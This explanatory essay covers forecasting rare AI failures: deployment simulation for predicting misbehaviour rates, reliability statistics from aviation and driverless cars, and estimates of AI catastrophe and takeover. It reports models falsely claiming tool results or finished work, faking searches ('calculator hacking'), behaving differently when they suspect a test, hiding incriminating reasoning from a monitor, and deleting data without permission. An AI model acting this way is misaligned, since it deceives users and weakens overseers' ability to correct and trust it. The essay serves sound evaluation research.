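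Small differences in wording can matter too, even when nobody is attacking the model. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one hateful request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. The researchers could still predict the worst case among unseen queries, but this was an easy case because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

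Eshra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing how they generated their random prompts. This shifted the estimated probability of the same behaviour in the same model by up to two orders of magnitude. They argue that each way of generating prompts defines a different quantity, so a model has no failure rate independent of the queries it receives. Their prompts, mostly strange strings of words, are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but don't show how often a failure will occur in real use.

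### How does this compare with estimating a 1,000-year flood?

Estimating a 1,000-year flood from 50 years of records involves the same kind of extrapolation. The engineer ranks the yearly peaks, fits a curve and extends it far beyond the largest flood on record. The return period is 20 times the length of the record, while Jones and colleagues' longest worst-query forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test. The flood estimate is the smaller extrapolation by that measure, yet Benson was already criticizing such estimates in 1962.

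A river's record can also be missing a whole kind of dangerous flood. Suppose melting snow causes a river's ordinary floods, but a hurricane, which has a 1% chance of arriving in any year, would cause a far larger one. A 50-year record has about a 60% chance of containing no hurricane. If it contains none, no curve fitted to the snowmelt floods would reveal the danger.

AI testers can collect more data quickly. Checking a 1,000-year flood estimate against actual floods would take thousands of years, whereas a developer can check a forecast for 100,000 queries by running 100,000 more. The extra queries are useful only if they resemble what people will send. A river gauge records every flood that passes it, whatever the cause, but a test made before release contains only the kinds of query that its designers thought of or earlier users sent. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest continuing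 to measure elicitation probabilities on live traffic after release and updating the forecast as new kinds of query arrive.

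## Does a measured rate still hold when the model is replaced?

Measuring live traffic gives the failure rate of the model already in service. A developer about to replace that model needs the rate of its successor, which nobody has used yet. The simplest forecast is that the rate will stay the same, so if the old model wrote 56 harassing replies in every 100,000, the new one will too. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it is more accurate than that forecast.

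OpenAI has tried deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real messages that people sent to its predecessor (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
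2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast, and from here on the grading instructions stay fixed.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

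The last step can prove the forecast wrong. Conventional safety tests use difficult prompts chosen to provoke failures, so nobody can check their scores against ordinary use.

Models also have difficulty distinguishing replayed conversations from real ones. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of conventional tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

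The simulation covers only one reply at a time, and the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model over many messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Codex, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of deception or evasion, such as false claims about what a tool had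 returned.

### How close were the forecasts?

Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

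The correlation is not strong evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because even a crude forecast gets the rough order of these behaviours right. Some are more than 100 times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that rates would not change.

The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2's actual rate is also the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4.

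| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it predicted that invented facts would halve and that *calculator hacking* would almost disappear, and both became more common. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as though it had searched for the answer. This was 21 times as common as predicted. If the number of catastrophes were proportional to a failure rate underestimated by the same factor, catastrophes forecast to happen once a century would happen about once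 every five years.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and less accurate for nine. Both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 behaviours and the no-change forecast for 13, but the worst no-change error was only about fivefold. Williams and colleagues' planned test of whether the simulation was better on average gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

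The score in that test depends heavily on a few common behaviours, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. If invented facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average. Still, assuming no change was hard to beat, as it was for floods on American rivers.

The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and for three of the other nine. This grouping favours the simulation, though, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change.

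A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's older test, which reuses real prompts that had made earlier models fail. Both methods were used to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 across the three releases, the simulation predicted 12 correctly (92%) and the older test seven (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were about extremism, where every version had a perfect score, so the test could not indicate a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the older test in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine, both little better than chance.

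Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowing the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, around the time of the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The figures in the table come from this second set, so they could not have informed the decision to release the model. The first set did no better against the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) and did not clearly beat the older test (p = 0.13). After seeing the results, the researchers found mistakes in the figures for both rival methods, and correcting them made both look better. The final comparison with the older test gives p = 0.047, which the researchers say should not count as confirmation.

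### Changed conversations or an imperfect simulation?

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was released and then used it to replay its real conversations with users. The model and conversations matched real use, so any difference in the failure rate had to come from the simulation. They also compared this simulated rate with the one they got by replaying older GPT-5.2 conversations with GPT-5.4. Both rates came from the same model and simulation, so any difference between them had to come from the conversations.

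The two errors multiply:

forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new ones) × (simulated rate on new conversations / actual rate)

They can also cancel out. If changed conversations doubled the forecast and a flawed simulation halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

The flawed simulation caused most of the largest errors. The researchers found that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT users get, a problem they have since fixed. A reply may also depend on a web page or file that has changed since the original conversation, which makes it harder to simulate.

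This is fairly good news for developers, who can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will behave. But the result comes from successive versions of one product over a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn that it is not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, if a new model could make payments and the old one couldn't, few old conversations would contain a request to pay someone.

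Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the results realistic, they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra material, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

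### Rates that move while the model stays the same

The researchers also had to choose how far back to look for conversations. A long window includes more kinds of use and smooths out seasonal patterns, while a short one is closer to what people will ask next. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, and the measurements after release ran from 12 to 26 March, so even the newest conversations were 40 days old when the measurements began.

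Williams and colleagues later concluded that more recent conversations might have been better, because rates also change while a model is in service. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's months of service than from one model to the next. Replacing the model had a larger effect only for the behaviours with the largest changes. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those months, so users did not cause all of this variation. A rate measured over a few weeks may therefore be out of date before the developer replaces the model.

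### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if 200,000 replies contained no failures, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 200,000. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure with a rate of one in 200,000 would happen 12,500 times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to find rarer failures. This would not help if a danger arises only from a new capability and no old conversation triggers it.

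The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. But this was an easy case, because calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the versions they studied. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misalignment. They concluded that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000, assuming the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

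### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Outside researchers can't repeat the main test, because ChatGPT conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results for 19 behaviours with private production data.

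The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Their correlation with actual rates was 0.65. This is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations are two to three years old and two-thirds of them contain no more than two user messages. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those prompts. In a direct comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

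The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours linked to agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest, but an average error of only 3.6 times across all eight forms of misalignment, including these six. The two figures can't both be averages of the same quantity, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The forecasts were probably worse for these behaviours because short chats from 2023 contain little work with tools.

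Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some deception is hard to recognise without it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it became about three times as large.

### Published forecasts

OpenAI now includes some of these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The table shows the harassment forecasts from the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026).

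| Model | Month | Forecast harassment rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 8.6 |

The sixfold drop in July reflects a change in OpenAI's simulation rather than a safer model. When OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new version, it found no significant difference in harassment, so the rates in the three cards can't be read as a trend.

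For this reason, OpenAI now emphasises the predicted change between two models in the same simulation. A developer can multiply that change by the old model's actual rate, which removes any error that affects both models equally. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000, when its actual rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which is 3% lower. Reducing 56.0 by 3% gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its actual rate of 63.4 than the unadjusted 36.5. For disallowed sexual content, however, the adjustment would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110.

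For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health. Its statistical test has a 10% chance of a false alarm for each behaviour, so on average one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed. The simulation produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version underestimated the same behaviour 21-fold.

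To check the new simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only how faithful the simulation is, not the effect of changes in what people ask. A forum announcement of the method, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had argued that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards", but OpenAI could not fairly compare its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release because the simulation had changed too much. It promised to make such checks possible in future.

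OpenAI has also used the method to compare coding agents on its employees' work. In July, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company, which suggests that the method can predict relative change.

The next comparison favoured the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 replayed coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a larger gap than chance would plausibly produce. OpenAI treats the result as a sign of risk inside the company, not as a measure of how often customers will see such behaviour.

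Even the relative improvement is uncertain, because Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning included this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But that check can exclude only suspicions that a model writes down, and the monitor also relies on written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so flags may have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

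## What does a safe record prove after the system has been updated?

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors faced this problem decades before AI developers did. The software in these systems must fail so rarely that a test will probably show no failures, and someone will eventually change it. The engineers have worked out how much a clean record proves about the program that produced it and, more recently, how much of that evidence still applies after the program changes.

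### A billion hours

Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft system to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

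Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see a single copy fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. A test with no failures is quicker but still impractical, since the rule of three requires 3 billion clean hours to support a limit of one failure per billion hours. In a footnote, they add that the problem is even harder when the failure probability changes, because testers must estimate it separately for each point in time.

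Some engineers hoped to use *reliability growth models* to extrapolate from the improvement they saw as they fixed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. The trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the common bugs first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

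Civil aviation authorities have responded by checking that developers followed good practice, without asking for a measured software failure rate. British nuclear guidelines of the time didn't allow anyone to claim that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Suppose a program has run for s hours without failing. Its hazard rate, λ, is constant but unknown, and the observer begins with almost no idea what it is, so every possible value gets equal weight. A program with rate λ gets through s hours with probability e^(−λs). After the test, the weight on each rate is therefore proportional to e^(−λs), and scaling the weights so that they add up to one gives s × e^(−λs). The chance of another t hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λt) under those weights:

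P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × s × e^(−λs) dλ = s/(s + t)

When t equals s, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours. It has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting another 9,000 hours, and about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that equal weights are unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. But the conclusion then depends mostly on that prior knowledge. They consider an observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, that observer must have believed before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

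### Why an update breaks the argument

The formula uses the same λ for the past and the future. An update produces a different program with its own λ, and hours of operation before the update are not direct evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much damage it does, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. In some large systems that engineers had been repairing for years, a further fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

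Under some safety standards, the old record therefore no longer counts after an update. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. A developer that released an update every month would never have more than a month's evidence, which under the rule above would give it an even chance of getting through the next month safely.

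Growth models instead treat successive versions as one series. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted these models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars, while the company kept updating the software. They concluded that the models could help plan tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next, so each version still needs some road testing of its own.

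*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) showed that using engineers' beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in a million uses and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10. If those odds also applied to the new system, 1,000 tests without a failure would practically rule out the bad case. But the redesign may have improved the bad case to one failure in 1,000, which makes the fault harder to find. A system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so even after the new system passes, there is still about a 4% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses.

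### Carrying part of the record across

Salako and colleagues think discarding the old record completely is too harsh, because small changes can ruin a system but rarely do. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a weight to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in detail. The conservative method needs only a few statements that evidence can support. It then takes the least favourable conclusion from all the priors consistent with those statements.

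Their example is a driverless car. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the engineers are 90% confident that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and they want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a car that is barely more dangerous than a human driver, because that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. After 75.5 million miles without a death, the odds in favour of the safe car have risen from 9:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

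Suppose the company updates the software after the old version has driven 300 million miles without a death. The engineers are 90% confident in each version, as before, and 95% confident that the update did not make the car more dangerous. Under one of the paper's formulas, the worst prior consists of the four cases in this table.

| Old version | New version | Weight before the old record | Weight after it |
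|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than a human | 100 times safer than a human | 85% | 94.0% |
| Barely worse than a human | Barely worse than a human | 5% | 0.3% |
| Almost perfect | Barely worse than a human | 5% | 5.7% |
| Fails constantly | 100 times safer than a human | 5% | 0% |

The engineers are 94% confident in the new version before it has driven. Driving it 19 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 95%, so the old record has saved them about 56 million miles of testing.

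The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the third case, in which the update made a good car worse. More driving with the old version can't reduce that risk. A very long record even lowers confidence in the new version, to only 86% after 10 billion clean miles, because a record that good suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and the only such case in the table is the one where the update did harm. This drop results from always looking for the worst case. Engineers with evidence against that combination could add it to their statements and avoid the problem.

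The calculation also assumes that each version has a constant chance of failure per mile, that miles are independent, and that nobody has died. It depends most on the 95% confidence in the update, which Salako and colleagues say should come from how often similar changes have made things worse. That record may be discouraging for an AI developer, since five of the six failures given earlier from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 became more common in the newer model.

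The method can also be used when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that had driven safely in winter and would now drive in summer. They assumed that dangerous situations were less common in summer. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. They left software updates for future work.

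### Permission for a few months at a time

A developer can also limit a safety claim to a shorter period and less use. A new airliner can carry passengers before anyone has shown that the type will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests starting with enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass safely, the larger record can support flying more aircraft for the next six.

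Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far ahead such a record can reach. They begin with P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, let x be the chance that it would have got through the past record anyway. The chance of getting through a further period k times as long as the record is then

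[P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. A very faulty system would already have failed, and a barely faulty one would probably keep going, so the worst value lies in between. With P = 82% and k = 1, the worst value of x is about 0.48, which gives an answer of 95%. The same record gave an even chance when we started from near ignorance.

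With P = 90%, a clean record gives at least a 94% chance of getting through five times as much driving. If the fleet stays the same size, two clean months therefore cover the next ten. A growing fleet does that much driving sooner. Bishop and colleagues found that when a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the period covered is only 1.45 times as long as the record.

Many AI services grow faster than that. If usage has always tripled every year, total past usage has too, and the service will take only about 1.6 years to add five times that total. This period stays the same however many years pass without a catastrophe.

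These results apply to a system that doesn't change. They also require a real chance that the system has no dangerous fault, which is plausible for a simple controller. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence that consumer cars on public roads are free of such faults, although they suggest an approximation for short trials. It is even harder to believe that a language model has no dangerous fault, because its words are chosen partly at random.

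### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives the best-known estimate for driverless cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance (Strigini, 2021). This is another case of the rule of three, since 3 deaths divided by 275 million miles is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate used in the report.

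Waymo's self-driving cars had traveled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company says that is still not enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would produce only about three deaths.

Injuries are much easier to compare. Going by Waymo's figures, its cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. That is 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

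| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

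Waymo chose the methods, but outsiders can check them because the company publishes its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

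### What the 82% assumes

The overall figure depends on where the cars drove. Waymo's injury rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between cities, but the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4, so the improvement depends heavily on the local drivers. If Waymo had done all its driving in Los Angeles, the overall figure would have been 65%. The figure also depends on the comparison used. San Francisco has the largest improvement in Waymo's table, but the IIHS study, which covered all police-reportable crashes and an earlier period, found only 35% fewer crashes there, a smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

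The figure also combines every software version that has carried passengers without a driver. Waymo says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles count for more because the service has grown. Pooling the versions is reasonable for describing what has happened so far, but using the result as a forecast assumes that the next version will resemble the average of the earlier ones. If a new release doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles, the overall improvement would fall by less than one percentage point, and anyone watching only the headline figure would miss it. The release's own miles would include about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so that warning could appear within weeks. Waymo relies on separate safety checks to approve each release, and treats the crash record as a test of whether those checks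 work.

The record does not include the events of autumn 2026. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, 2026). Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, 2026).

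The freeway incidents would not have changed the 82% even if they had happened before July, because that figure excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. They are still evidence of risk. Several cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a common cause in their shared software.

### Why the method works better for cars than for catastrophes

Waymo's record is informative because injury crashes are common enough that a few weeks of driving after an update can reveal a large change in their rate. Deaths are too rare for that, and a catastrophe that kills thousands would be far rarer.

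The unit of exposure is also stable. A mile on the same street is much the same task from one software version to the next, unlike a request to an AI agent.

Finally, people drive on the same roads as Waymo, so the IIHS study could compare Waymo's 50 million miles with 222 billion human ones. Waymo can therefore show that it improves on an existing risk without proving that its own risk is tiny. For a catastrophe that only a new AI capability makes possible, there is no human rate for comparison, so a developer would have to justify the absolute risk.

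## Can a yearly rate be given for a catastrophe that has never happened?

No asteroid has killed a million people in recorded history, but forecasters can still estimate how often one would. In 2024 Samotsvety, a forecasting group, started with asteroids the size of the one that exploded over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908, which arrive about every 300 years. The group gave each a 0.3% chance of hitting a city dense enough for a million deaths, which comes to one such disaster every 100,000 years. Larger asteroids are rarer but more destructive and add about the same risk again, bringing the total to about one disaster every 50,000 years.

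This works because asteroids have kept arriving at a fairly steady rate, whether or not they hit anyone. The forecasters had no such record for AI. Six of them estimated the probability that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster estimated a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within the decade, with a 70% chance of that many deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't. That gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. Another said their estimate wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

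The word "return" also fits badly. Human extinction can't happen twice, so it has no average gap between events. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could in principle happen again, but the survivors would probably build AI differently or not at all, which would change the odds of a second one. The average wait for the first event doesn't work either, because it is infinite if there is any chance that the event never happens. Past survival is weak evidence about the odds of extinction, since anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinctions, however high the odds were.

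An analyst can still state the risk between two dates, or the hazard rate, which is the chance per year given that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

### Is the danger in waiting or in taking a step?

A hazard rate is most useful for a danger that is present all the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a *state risk*, because it comes from being in a particular state, and contrasts it with a *step risk*, which comes from moving to a new one. *State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. It calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The total risk from a step doesn't generally depend on how long the step takes.

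Suppose the first release of a new kind of AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is no danger before or afterwards. If the release happens within the next ten years, the average yearly probability over that decade is 0.5%, which makes the catastrophe a "200-year event". If the developer postpones the release to the following decade, the average over the 20 years is 0.25%, and the catastrophe becomes a "400-year event", even though the release is just as dangerous as before unless the developer uses the delay to make the system safer.

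If a developer takes similar steps every few months, an analyst can convert the risk per step into a yearly probability, as with the faulty releases discussed earlier. A first release happens only once, so its risk is clearer as a probability for that release.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made both kinds of estimate for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), giving the risk over 10 years, over 50 years and per event. The estimates come from *reference classes*, groups of past events that the arrival of AGI might resemble. One class is inventions that seemed threatening. None has wiped out humanity, so the observed rate is zero, and Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

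0.5/(n + 1)

The estimate is about 6% with seven past inventions and about 0.6% with 80, so it depends on how many inventions seem threatening enough to count, which is a matter of judgement. Freitas-Groff's published estimates for this class range from 0.61% to 6.33%. Across all the reference classes, the estimates of the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

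### Forecasts from a panel of experts

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. It includes AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with exceptional records in geopolitical forecasting) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words in total explaining their answers.

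The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The survey asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

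The table gives the median expert's forecasts and the average hazards they imply. To get the hazard for 2030 to 2050 under rapid progress, start with the chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe, 99%, and the chance of reaching 2050 without one, 95%. The average yearly hazard is

ln(0.99/0.95)/20 = 0.0021, or about 1 in 485

| Period | Slow: risk by end of period | Slow: average yearly hazard | Rapid: risk by end of period | Rapid: average yearly hazard |
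|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 1 in 5,600 | 1% | 1 in 450 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1% | 1 in 2,200 | 5% | 1 in 485 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2% | 1 in 4,900 | 10% | 1 in 925 |

Rapid progress raises the risk more than twelvefold by 2030 and about fivefold by 2050 and by 2100. In both scenarios, the hazard after 2050 is about half that of the previous two decades.

### What would a single return period hide?

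A 10% risk by 2100 under rapid progress averages out to about 1 in 700 a year. Calling the catastrophe a "700-year event" would hide that the yearly risk falls after 2050. It would also hide why, and quite different beliefs about AI can produce the same forecasts.

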